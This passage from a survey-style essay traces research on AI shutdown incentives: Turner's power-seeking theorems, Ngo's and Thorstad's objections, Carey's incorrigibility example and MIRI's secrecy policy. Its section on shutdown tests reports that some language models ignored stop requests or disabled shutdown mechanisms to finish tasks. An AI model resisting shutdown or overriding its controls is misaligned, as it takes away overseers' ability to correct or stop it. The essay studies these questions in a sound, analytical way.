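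Turner also explained the work on the Technical AI Safety Podcast and for much of his AXRP episode. His series of forum posts, *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, presents the ideas informally and extends the definition of power to games with several players. The 2021 paper thanks 29 people by name for feedback, including Hubinger, Carey, Hadfield-Menell, Filan and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Many of the field's active researchers had therefore read a draft or discussed the work before it appeared at the conference, whereas Holtman had to attract such readers with a forum announcement.

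Turner told Filan that people working on alignment already broadly agreed with the paper's conclusion, and that perhaps a handful had shifted their views significantly. Some were suspicious of his model because he had found conditions under which power-seeking fails. He thought the first paper alone should not greatly change anyone's estimate of the real-world risk. In May 2023 he added a note to the forum post, now titled *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

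### Citing the theorems and building on them

Later papers use the theorems in different ways. Some, such as Biyani and colleagues' paper on stop-request experiments, cite them to support a worry and then do something unrelated. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites them as evidence that power-seeking is more than an intuition. It also notes that the 2021 result concerns most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and that nobody knows whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* cites both of Turner's papers too, though it studies non-power-seeking and whether it lasts.

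Philosophers have studied the theorems more closely, often to dispute what they prove about catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines which step of the argument for catastrophe the theorems could support. An agent that avoids shutdown makes a takeover harder to stop, but this does not show that the agent would find a takeover useful.

The clearest example of work that builds on the theorems is *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), whose result Thorstad later criticised. Krakovna and Kramar studied what happens when a trained agent enters a situation unlike any in its training. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, but many functions may fit that behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the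 level during training, so an agent might have learned to value either the coin or the end of the level.

Training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited. If shutdown and every other state the agent can now reach are new to it, swapping their rewards does not affect the fit to its training. This let Krakovna and Kramar apply the 2022 theorem. If there are n suitable states to swap with shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit, which is again three quarters when n is three.

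In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a state is suitable if the agent can return to it often enough that its discounted visits add up to more than one. The threshold is one because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. At a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, a room where the agent can stay for good is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. They also assume that rewards are never negative. They list this assumption, along with the equal likelihoods that Thorstad disputed, among the simplifications for later work to relax.

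This paper uses Turner's mathematics rather than just citing it, but it came from people close to him. Krakovna had commented on a draft of the 2021 paper, and Turner and Shah both commented on hers.

A more independent extension appeared two years later in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney called the 2021 paper the closest precedent for his positive results, but considered Turner's setting too narrow because it assumes that an agent maximises a discounted sum of per-step rewards. He instead used finite decision trees, in which an agent can value the final outcomes in any way. He kept the idea that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should treat every permutation of its values as equally likely.

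Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that in many situations, no suitable measure of power can rank all of an agent's options unless we know something about the agent's goals. The claim is therefore less predictive than it seems, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney, an outsider, found Turner's question and central idea worth developing, though he replaced the formal model.

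### Hard mathematics and a familiar conclusion

Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper has 12 pages of main text and 44 with its appendices, longer than Holtman's first paper. Readers found it hard. One forum user, who understood instrumental convergence well and considered it a very simple idea, could not follow the paper after several hours. The critic who raised the problem of random ghosts had spent more than 40 hours on successive versions, counted about 19 non-trivial definitions, and still wanted a simple description of the environments the main claim applied to. Turner agreed that the paper should explain this more clearly.

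Difficult mathematics alone therefore can't explain why other formal papers received so little notice. Whether a reader has to work through the proofs before using the result seems to matter more. Most people in the field already believed Turner's conclusion, and he could convey the main idea with a few end states and a swap, so they could cite the theorem without checking it. A sceptical reader could not do the same with Holtman's claim to have solved an open problem. Turner also had a prestigious venue, well-connected co-authors and a gift for publicity, and one case can't show how much each of these contributed.

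The difficulty of the theorems may still have limited how many people built on them. Krakovna and Kramar used the 2022 version, which gave them three conditions to check, instead of the 2021 version, which relied on exact symmetries between sets of long-run behaviours. Their main text needed only a few pages of proof. The 2022 version was easier to extend, although Turner was already known for the harder 2021 version.

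Many people thus noticed, discussed and cited the power-seeking theorems, but fewer used them to prove or design something new. According to the theorems, many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Someone designing a corrigible agent, as Hudson and Nayebi did, already assumes this and needs a way to remove that reason, which the theorems do not provide.

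## Richard Ngo's objection to theorems about optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to Turner's theorems in a series of forum comments, arguing that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. Turner disagreed at length, but later decided that Ngo had been right.

The exchange probably took place in 2020. Turner published his first results in 2019, and in the comments he still describes them as applying only to finite, fully observable environments, a restriction he dropped in his 2022 paper.

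### Skill and cheat sheets

Turner began with the claim behind *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, that most reward functions give an agent strong reasons to seek power, and so to avoid shutdown.

He allowed an exception for rules that score a whole history of the world at once, instead of adding up scores step by step as a reward function does. Any behaviour is optimal for some rule of this kind. For example, a robot that stands still forever is perfectly rational if that history scores 1 and every other history scores 0. Turner suspected that a rule picked at random from all of these might give no reason to seek power, but that most of the simple rules might give one.

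Ngo replied that the answer depends on how the agent develops. If developers took an agent that could already make long-term plans but had no goals, and trained it on a random reward function, it would probably learn to seek power. But developers start with a network that has random weights. Ngo expected such a network to get stuck in a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change improves, before it could represent anything like a goal. Developers also choose the rewards at every later stage of training, so they might end up with intelligent planners that lack whatever it takes to be ambitious on a large scale.

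For example, a robot might face a fork with shutdown one way and three rooms the other. An optimal, far-sighted robot avoids shutdown under three quarters of the possible reward assignments. Suppose that half of all trained networks stumble on shutdown first, collect its reward and never explore further, while the rest learn the optimal route. Then only three eighths of the networks avoid shutdown. If the first half got stuck in one of the rooms instead, seven eighths would avoid it. The theorem doesn't model training, so it can't be used to predict which of these outcomes to expect.

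Turner agreed that the path of training matters too. Ngo then went further and called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that a human optimally designed for reproductive success would probably be born with vast amounts of knowledge, but that we can learn nothing from this about how actual people behave.

Turner pointed out that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Q-learning is the standard example. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for the total score the agent expects after taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects that entry:

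Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. If the current entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is ½, then the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry moves halfway there, to 4.75. The table converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

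A neural network uses the same weights to make estimates for many states, so correcting its estimate for one state can spoil estimates that were already good, and the general proof no longer holds. Turner conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover only tables with a separate entry for each state, which nobody uses for serious work. Ngo concluded that almost none of the interesting agents have a proof of convergence. He added that anyone choosing between an algorithm that works and one with a proof will take the one that works.

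Ngo's deeper objection was that an optimal policy is a different kind of thing from a skilled agent. Turner's forum post applies his theory to a game with the rules of noughts and crosses, in which each final board has a random reward. In one position the player has six moves, of which five end the game at once and the sixth leaves five other final boards within reach. For a player who cares enough about the future, the sixth move is best for 50 per cent of reward functions, and each of the others is best for 10 per cent.

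An optimal policy for this game is a list of the best move for every board. Ngo called such a list a cheat sheet, which looks like skill when the game is very simple. In a setting like the real world, the list would be impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to work out.

Ngo compared optimal policies to two famous abstractions, AIXI and Blockhead. AIXI is a theoretical agent that makes the best possible use of its evidence but that no computer can run. Ngo regarded it as brute-force search, which resembles intelligence only in the infinite limit. Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, converses like a person by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Ngo thought that most people on the forum would laugh at drawing conclusions about intelligence from Blockhead, but that they accepted other abstractions just as remote from reality.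 He also pointed out that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it.

### Turner's defence of the simplified problem

Turner compared his model to a spherical cow. He argued that someone who starts with a sphere and then asks which differences from a real cow matter will get further than someone who only says that cows aren't spheres. Ngo replied that Turner's sphere had infinite mass, so what looked like a prediction that the cow would roll downhill was really a prediction that the hill would fall into a black hole. He thought some abstract models leave people knowing less than they did before, and that Turner had not shown that his was useful.

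Turner replied that we can often tell what a very capable agent won't do. He couldn't say how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, the theorems show that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on. For a goal chosen at random, people can usually think of a better plan than dying, so an agent at least as capable should think of one too, even if it isn't optimal.

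He also sketched how to extend the theory to real learning algorithms. Let A be an algorithm that takes an environment M and a reward function R and produces a policy, A(M, R). Its average return in state s is

∫ V(A(M, R), R, s, γ) dF(R)

where V is the discounted score that this policy earns under R, and F describes how likely each reward function is. At the fork, with random rewards between 0 and 1, an algorithm that picked one of the four end states at random would average ½ per step in the long run, compared with ⅘ for an optimal one. The definition is clear enough, but using it requires knowing which policy A will produce. For a neural network, this is exactly what Ngo said nobody could learn from theorems about optimality.

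Turner recognised that the inference from optimal agents to merely capable ones can fail. If the laws of physics would make an agent all-powerful after it performed some long and bizarre sequence of actions, nearly every goal would make that sequence optimal, but no real agent would find it. The inference is safe only where the advantage is easy to see. Avoiding shutdown is a good candidate because its advantage is usually obvious.

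In his final comment, Ngo raised a difficulty that the Kasparov argument doesn't resolve. Training adjusts an agent to earn more reward, but the danger comes afterwards, when the agent pursues whatever goals it has learned. These goals may be distributed very differently from the reward functions in the theorems. For example, gradient descent might easily produce agents that follow rules and rarely produce agents that plan towards an outcome. Kasparov avoids checkmate because he is trying to win, but a rule-follower need not be trying to bring about any outcome. In that case, networks trained on almost any reward could do well without seeking power.

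Turner accepted that the difference between goals and reward functions mattered. He still thought the theorems described what a superintelligent agent wouldn't do if it pursued the reward its developers had specified, and he remained highly sceptical that studying them made anyone reason worse.

### What Turner took back

Turner published his change of mind in a 2022 forum essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and is not generally something a trained agent wants.

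In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that got the rubbish into the bin. If the robot later discovers that the button controls its rewards, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button. An agent could still come to value reward itself, but anyone who claims it would has to explain why training would have that result.

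If this is right, the reward functions counted in the theorems are training signals, not goals. Turner later returned to the exchange and added that ignoring Ngo on this point had been "a serious error" that made his own work far less useful. He still thought the theorems might apply to a utility function that an agent contains and uses in its own planning. The proofs are equally valid on this reading, but they don't show whether trained networks contain such a function.

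The change affected how he presented the second paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. When he announced it, he wrote that he was far more excited about shard theory, his newer account of how training builds an agent's values. He had put off sharing the paper because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly mistaken and feared that another theorem would make them worse. He thought the first paper made the mistake about reward very strongly and the second less strongly.

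In January 2023 he added caveats about reward to the online version of the first paper, which he thought made it at least passable. In the May note, he called his forum post "practically irrelevant to alignment", though also beautiful and technically correct. He complained that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and he expected it to damage readers' intuitions unless they had thoroughly absorbed the 2022 essay.

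In the note, Turner used "practically irrelevant" only of the post about optimal policies, not of all the power-seeking theorems. He thought the 2022 paper had at least a chance of applying to realistic agents and was the better paper for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine-learning researchers. He also remained proud of the first paper.

### Wanting money and robbing banks

Suppose that trained networks did pursue reward functions after all. The 2024 critique by Thorstad finds other gaps between the theorems and the conclusion that AI may destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

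- Some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will in fact pursue those things.
- They will pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that Turner's theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about losing control.

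This is a serious problem for that argument but a much smaller one for the shutdown problem. If a warehouse robot disables its off switch to avoid losing points, its designers have failed, even if the robot would never try to take over anything. Anyone trying to build a corrigible agent has reason to worry if many agents would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also criticises how the theorems model agents. One criticism is what he calls the wise fool problem: the argument for catastrophe requires agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorems model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider a badly incomplete account of human thought. Like Ngo, he distinguishes what training rewards from what a network learns to pursue. He adds that existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements, so anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to ignore morality needs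 to argue for that claim.

He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices they will actually make. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but that too needs an argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that with so few assumptions we can expect agents to favour only keeping their options, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. Even that short list is worrying for shutdown, because switching an agent off leaves it with few options.

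Another objection is that some of the modelled threats may have easy technical fixes. The 2015 results of Soares and colleagues provide part of the answer, because neither a fixed score for shutting down nor utility indifference solved the shutdown problem. But these results also concern agents that maximise an explicit utility function, so Ngo's question about trained networks applies to them too.

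### Giving the theorems a learned goal

Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 theorem is the most direct attempt to answer Ngo's objection mathematically. It shows that if n suitable states can be swapped with shutdown, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the agent's training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

This answers part of Ngo's objection, since the learned goal can now differ from the reward, but the rest still applies. The agent's goal must still be a reward function, and the agent must act optimally for that goal both during training and afterwards. An agent that had learned a rule such as "stop when told" and followed it would not fit the model well. The theorem also requires shutdown to be new to the agent, and developers who train a model on many shutdown requests are trying to make it familiar.

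The assumption that every fitting reward function is equally likely is doing much of the work, as a small change to the calculation shows. Suppose that training makes each function favouring shutdown k times as likely as each of its swapped counterparts. The guaranteed share of agents that avoid shutdown becomes

n/(n + k)

With three suitable states, the share is three quarters at k = 1, one half at k = 3 and one tenth at k = 27. If training instead makes functions that favour shutdown less likely, the share rises above three quarters. Thorstad objects to this theorem on the grounds that real systems generalise from their training, which amounts to saying that nobody has shown k to be close to 1. The theorem doesn't provide a way to measure k, which would require many trained networks and a method for reading their goals.

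### Shutdown tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could test the practical question directly on language models. They gave models a task, told them partway through that someone was about to stop them, and recorded what happened. In general, tests in 2025 and 2026 found that most models complied most of the time, but some sometimes ignored the request or disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Compliance rates differed widely between models and changed with the wording of the instructions. In Biyani and colleagues' experiment, even the most resistant model complied in almost nine out of ten trials.

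That figure does not refute the theorem, because it comes from trials with a handful of models whose developers had trained them to follow instructions. The three quarters in Krakovna and Kramar's example is a share of reward functions. A model might comply in every trial and still be one of the minority of agents that the theorem allows for. To test the theorem properly, researchers would need to train many networks on reward functions that differ only by swaps, then measure what share of the networks avoid shutdown.

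Cases where a model resists shutdown don't confirm the theorems either. A model may work around a stop request because its instructions emphasised finishing the task, because it misread the request, or because it copied a pattern from its training data. None of these explanations involves a goal for which staying on is the best plan.

Gallego's experiment with the warehouse robot is closer to Turner's argument about capable agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not an optimal policy for the warehouse, but it found the route over the button, as Turner would have predicted for an agent that could see the advantage. But Gallego had supplied the score, so the result shows that a model can find a useful plan for a given goal. Ngo had asked which goals a network acquires when it isn't given one. One-bit warnings were enough to send the model back to the direct route, which fits Thorstad's suspicion that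 some of these threats have simple fixes.

Defenders of the theory can argue that current models are too weak to test it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubted that such reasoning was a good guide to near-term systems. One forum writer replied that power-seeking describes a great deal in economics, biology and computer security, and that it will describe AI systems once they are powerful enough. Turner and Tadepalli made a more careful version of this prediction, that better training methods will be more retargetable. If so, we can learn little about the theorems from tests on today's models, but it is also hard to say what evidence from those models could support the theorems.

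### Whether the objection kept readers away

Ngo's objection is strongest against the 2021 power-seeking paper, which concerns optimal policies for a given reward function and draws conclusions about advanced AI. It is weaker against the 2022 sequel, which covers many kinds of decision-makers but still requires that changing the reward changes what the agent ends up pursuing.

Causal influence diagrams also describe optimal behaviour, but engineers can use them to compare two training methods without claiming that either will produce an optimal agent. Farquhar and colleagues made such a comparison for language models in 2025. Holtman's design faces a different objection. He specified the agent's utility function himself, and Hubinger told him in 2019 that the difficulty was whether anyone could put it into a trained network.

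Ngo's objection applies less to Carey's paper on assistance games than to the other formal papers, because Carey's main result is negative. If a safety scheme fails for an ideally rational robot, anyone proposing it needs a good explanation of why it would work for a real one. Turner made this point to Ngo about optimal policies in general, and it remains the best defence of studying them. Turner's paper got more attention than Carey's, but the reverse should have happened if the objection had driven the field's choices.

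Hubinger and Ngo had both stated the doubt publicly before the 2021 paper reached NeurIPS, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. The conference still gave the paper a spotlight, researchers kept citing it, and Tarsney developed its central idea as late as 2025. Ngo's comments came too late to explain the first reactions to the papers by Carey and Holtman, though Hubinger's reached Holtman as soon as he announced his work. Turner's essay and warnings, which appeared in 2022 and 2023, may have discouraged later readers but cannot explain what happened earlier.

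Turner clearly lost one reader in this exchange. Ngo ended it by listing the reasons he expected to be sceptical of Turner's framework if he looked at it in more detail, and said he would rather spend the time writing up his own arguments. He could decide this without checking a proof, as Hubinger could with Holtman's paper. It is unknown how many others made the same decision without saying so.

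The objection's best-documented effect was on the production of new theorems. Turner knew the mathematics better than anyone and had done the most to publicise it. After he accepted the objection, he hesitated to promote his second paper, began studying how training shapes values, and recommended his essay on reward to people who planned to read only one of his alignment posts.

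## MIRI's 2018 decision to stop publishing by default

In 2018, MIRI withdrew from most public research, deciding to keep new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. Its reasons were quite different from those of Turner, who turned away from his theorems because he had lost confidence in them. Three of the four people who wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper worked at MIRI. If the formal papers lost much of their natural audience as a result of the decision, that could help explain why so few people used them.

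### Carey's sign error

MIRI's clearest follow-up to the 2015 paper was Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI (2017) announced on 31 August 2017. Carey was then an assistant research fellow at MIRI. MIRI supported the work, and Soares commented on a draft. By the time of the 2018 conference version, Carey had moved to Ought, another research organisation.

Carey's paper is a reply to the off-switch game, in which a robot leaves its off switch alone because it can learn something about what the human wants from an order to stop. Carey asked what happens if the programmers made a mistake in the robot's description of those wants.

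In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point to the human or pursue a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the plan is worth either 2 points or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and believes the plan is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it always prefers the plan. In the 5 per cent of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The average is therefore negative, because no other game is worth more than 2.

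An order to stop is normally good evidence about θ. But whatever θ is, the faulty robot expects at least 2 points from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so nothing it learns about θ will make it obey. Carey then tried a series of repairs.

| Design | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Below zero |
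| The switch overrides the robot | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids it | Below zero |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| The same, with utility indifference and a small cost for the detour | Shuts down | Above zero |
| The same, with utility indifference and a small gain from the detour | Avoids the switch | Below zero |

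Even reusing the switch's parts could provide the small gain. A designer could instead make the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes, but its choice would then be undefined. If ties go to the human, the robot defers whenever its actions could affect shutdown, so there is little point in giving it autonomy.

Carey also considered a safeguard from earlier work on assistance games. The robot follows orders for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if its model would have predicted those orders. This safeguard fails if the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict every order correctly, pass the trial and then do the bad action indefinitely.

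The theorems about assistance games assume that the robot has the right beliefs about what people want, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where such an assumption fails. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. The robot would need a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought this was feasible within the CIRL framework but did not build it.

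People working on assistance games noticed the paper. In the discussion of a later forum post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one contributor called Carey's point a real problem but said it had not led researchers to give up on the framework, since any method can fail if people implement it wrongly.

### The announcement

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, announced the policy on 22 November 2018 (Soares, 2018). MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

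The policy accompanied a line of research MIRI had begun in 2017, based on ideas from the three MIRI researchers who co-wrote the 2015 paper. They wanted a foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent. The work required engineers as well as mathematicians, and MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with theorists. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

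One reason for secrecy was the risk of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares wanted to spread MIRI's insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error in a calculation by computing a lower and an upper bound. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. But he thought the insights might turn out to be more like probability theory, which was central to the invention of modern machine learning, and that nobody could reliably tell in advance which kind they would be.

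Soares also reported that MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Another reason was the time publishing would take. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose, so he doubted that outsiders were getting much from them.

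These reasons apply unevenly to work on shutdown. A theorem about why an agent would resist being shut down looks more like interval arithmetic than probability theory, so the safety case for withholding it would have been weak. The argument about time applies to shutdown work as much as to MIRI's other work.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, get feedback and collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. But he was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere by withholding useful ideas. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

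MIRI kept some of its work public. It continued its older programme, Agent Foundations, and had just published *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

### Shutdown research at MIRI before and after the policy

MIRI had made little progress on corrigibility for years before the announcement. Each year it rated its progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It gave "error tolerance", the area that seems to have included corrigibility, a 1 for 2015, a 1 for 2016 and a 2 for 2017. It had predicted a 3 for both 2015 and 2016. Its work on logical uncertainty and related problems scored 5, 5 and 2 over the same three years.

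These figures come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, published that March. In it, Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, merged error tolerance into "robust delegation", a larger area concerned with building capable agents that people can trust with a task. MIRI still put corrigibility first among the area's central problems and recommended the 2015 paper as an introduction. But neither of its two examples of recent work was about shutdown, and Carey's paper, then about half a year old, was not on either list. Garrabrant predicted a 2 for the year.

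Four days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) sent out a newsletter that listed a new post called *Addressing Three Problems with Counterfactual Corrigibility*. Work on corrigibility was therefore still appearing in public, though probably not from MIRI. In its review of the year, MIRI left this post out of the list of its own 2018 posts on robust delegation, although it included a post by Armstrong from the same newsletter. None of the titles on the list mentions shutdown or corrigibility.

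The review rated the year's published progress on robust delegation at 1. The most significant public result concerned the tiling problem, which is roughly how an agent can trust the successors it builds. This is related to the 2015 demand about successors but does not involve a shutdown button. Soares had separately announced that he had solved the original version of the problem while working on the private research. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and the review still called it forthcoming.

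The low rating for 2018 is hard to interpret because it covered only published work, and more of MIRI's research stayed private than Garrabrant expected. MIRI stopped making these predictions because it could no longer tell what it would disclose. The ratings for 2015 to 2017 are more informative because they included results MIRI had not yet written up but intended to publish. They suggest work on shutdown was already slow when the policy began.

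### How the private research fared

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that MIRI was scaling back the new directions after making less concrete progress than it had expected. MIRI had spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

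MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, and warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. The public work it found most interesting that year was on Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where all of one's hypotheses may be wrong. Its public work closest to the mathematics of incentives was a paper by Armstrong and three DeepMind researchers on how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its reward function.

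Secrecy still affected MIRI's research in 2022 and 2023, when Thomas Kwa worked in a small team under Soares. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a forum dialogue, reports that the team could not pass on Soares's ideas without his approval. The team's own ideas often grew out of his, so members had to trace where each part of an idea came from before sharing it, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed thinking from the team. Kwa thought they had been too cautious. When an outside researcher eventually pointed out problems with the work, Kwa concluded that he would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. He also blamed the team's inexperience and its trouble communicating with Soares.

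By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now hoped governments would agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. This switch depends on governments' ability to stop developers and has little to do with an agent's incentives.

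In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee gave a personal view that the Agent Foundations research was a clear success. The employee also thought that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". MIRI's own accounts therefore give no sign that it withheld a solution to the shutdown problem under the policy, although outsiders can't check what it never released.

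### What the policy could have changed

The policy did not stop anyone from writing the formal papers. Carey's preprint came out more than a year before the policy, and the later papers were mostly by researchers who worked at DeepMind, at universities or alone.

Even after the policy began, MIRI's own researchers published work that others noticed. The heavily cited *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared in 2019. Garrabrant co-wrote it, as did Hubinger, who had been a MIRI research intern. Hubinger then joined MIRI's staff and published openly there in 2020.

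The policy could still have discouraged people from entering the field, and some readers worried about this at the time. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement, scored 53 and drew 12 comments. In one comment, Turner, who was planning a dissertation on topics that included corrigibility, wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he understood its reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial. He still went on to prove the power-seeking theorems. Someone less determined might have chosen another subject, but nobody in the thread reported doing so.

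Another commenter, Donald Hobson, worried about future researchers, who read MIRI's work to find out whether they are suited to the field. He suggested that researchers put even rough notes online once they were confident the notes were safe. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. David Manheim, who knew a similar problem from biosecurity, agreed that separating what you think about from what you can discuss has a real downside.

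MIRI continued to attract newcomers, at least in 2018, when it received more than 170 applications for 30 places on its summer programme and ran eight workshops for computer scientists. It was also trying to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, mainly because its new research directions needed a larger team. MIRI's Haskell code would not have continued the work in Carey's paper even if it had all been published, so the change of direction may have taken more people away from shutdown research than the secrecy did.

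The loss of MIRI's judgement is harder to dismiss. Readers without time to check Holtman's proofs would have valued an opinion from the people who had posed the problem. The policy allowed MIRI's staff to give one, since commenting on a public paper reveals no secrets. Hubinger gave his in 2019, but Yudkowsky had still not seen the paper in 2021.

Secrecy can't account for that, but another part of the 2018 announcement might. Soares wrote that explaining MIRI's thinking was no longer a priority, and he encouraged its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience, even in their public work.

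## Laboratory research agendas and the rise of language models

While MIRI was withdrawing from public research, safety research was growing at the companies that build AI. Such a company can pay several people to work on a problem and give them large models for testing their ideas, so its published plans are a good place to check whether it took up shutdown and incentive research. The best-known safety teams were at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

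### What the laboratories planned to do

DeepMind was working on AI shutdown before any of the formal papers of 2018–2022. In *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* (2016), Pickles described Orseau and Armstrong's joint project on safe interruptibility. A year later, Leike and colleagues listed this problem first among those their gridworlds tested.

Interruptibility became less prominent in September 2018, when DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog, which Victoria Krakovna announced on LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). The first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided the field into specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making it cope with surprises and attacks) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Interruptibility was one item under assurance. Ortega co-wrote the first theory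 paper on causal influence diagrams the following year, so at this point the laboratory's general plan and its formal work on incentives shared an author.

The fullest guide to all three companies in 2022 is Larsen and Lifland's survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). For 2023 it is *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), the first in a series of annual reviews. The table relies on these outside summaries for 2022 and 2023 and on the companies' own statements for the other years.

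| Year | Laboratory | Main lines of the plan | Shutdown or incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DeepMind | Test environments for eight safety problems | Safe interruptibility comes first |
| 2018 | DeepMind | Specification, robustness, assurance | Interruptibility is part of assurance |
| 2022 | OpenAI | Human feedback, AI help for human judges, automated alignment research | Neither |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Helpful, honest and harmless models; interpretability; scaling laws | Neither |
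| 2022–2023 | DeepMind | Debate between AI systems, goal misgeneralisation, threat models | Power-seeking is in the main threat model; causal incentives are one line of work |
| 2023 | OpenAI | An AI system that does alignment research | Neither |
| 2025 | DeepMind | Aligned models, plus security in case alignment fails | Neither in the abstract |
| 2026 | Anthropic | A written constitution used in training | Acceptance of human oversight |

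OpenAI's plan started from training on human feedback, as Christiano and colleagues had described it in 2017. This method breaks down when people can't tell whether an answer is good. OpenAI therefore wanted AI assistants to help people judge answers, and was already training models to summarise books and criticise their own work. Jan Leike, who had led the gridworlds paper, was by then directing OpenAI's safety team. According to Larsen and Lifland, he considered this problem of oversight the core difficulty of alignment. In 2017 he had put interruptibility first on DeepMind's list, but OpenAI's programme did not treat it as a separate problem.

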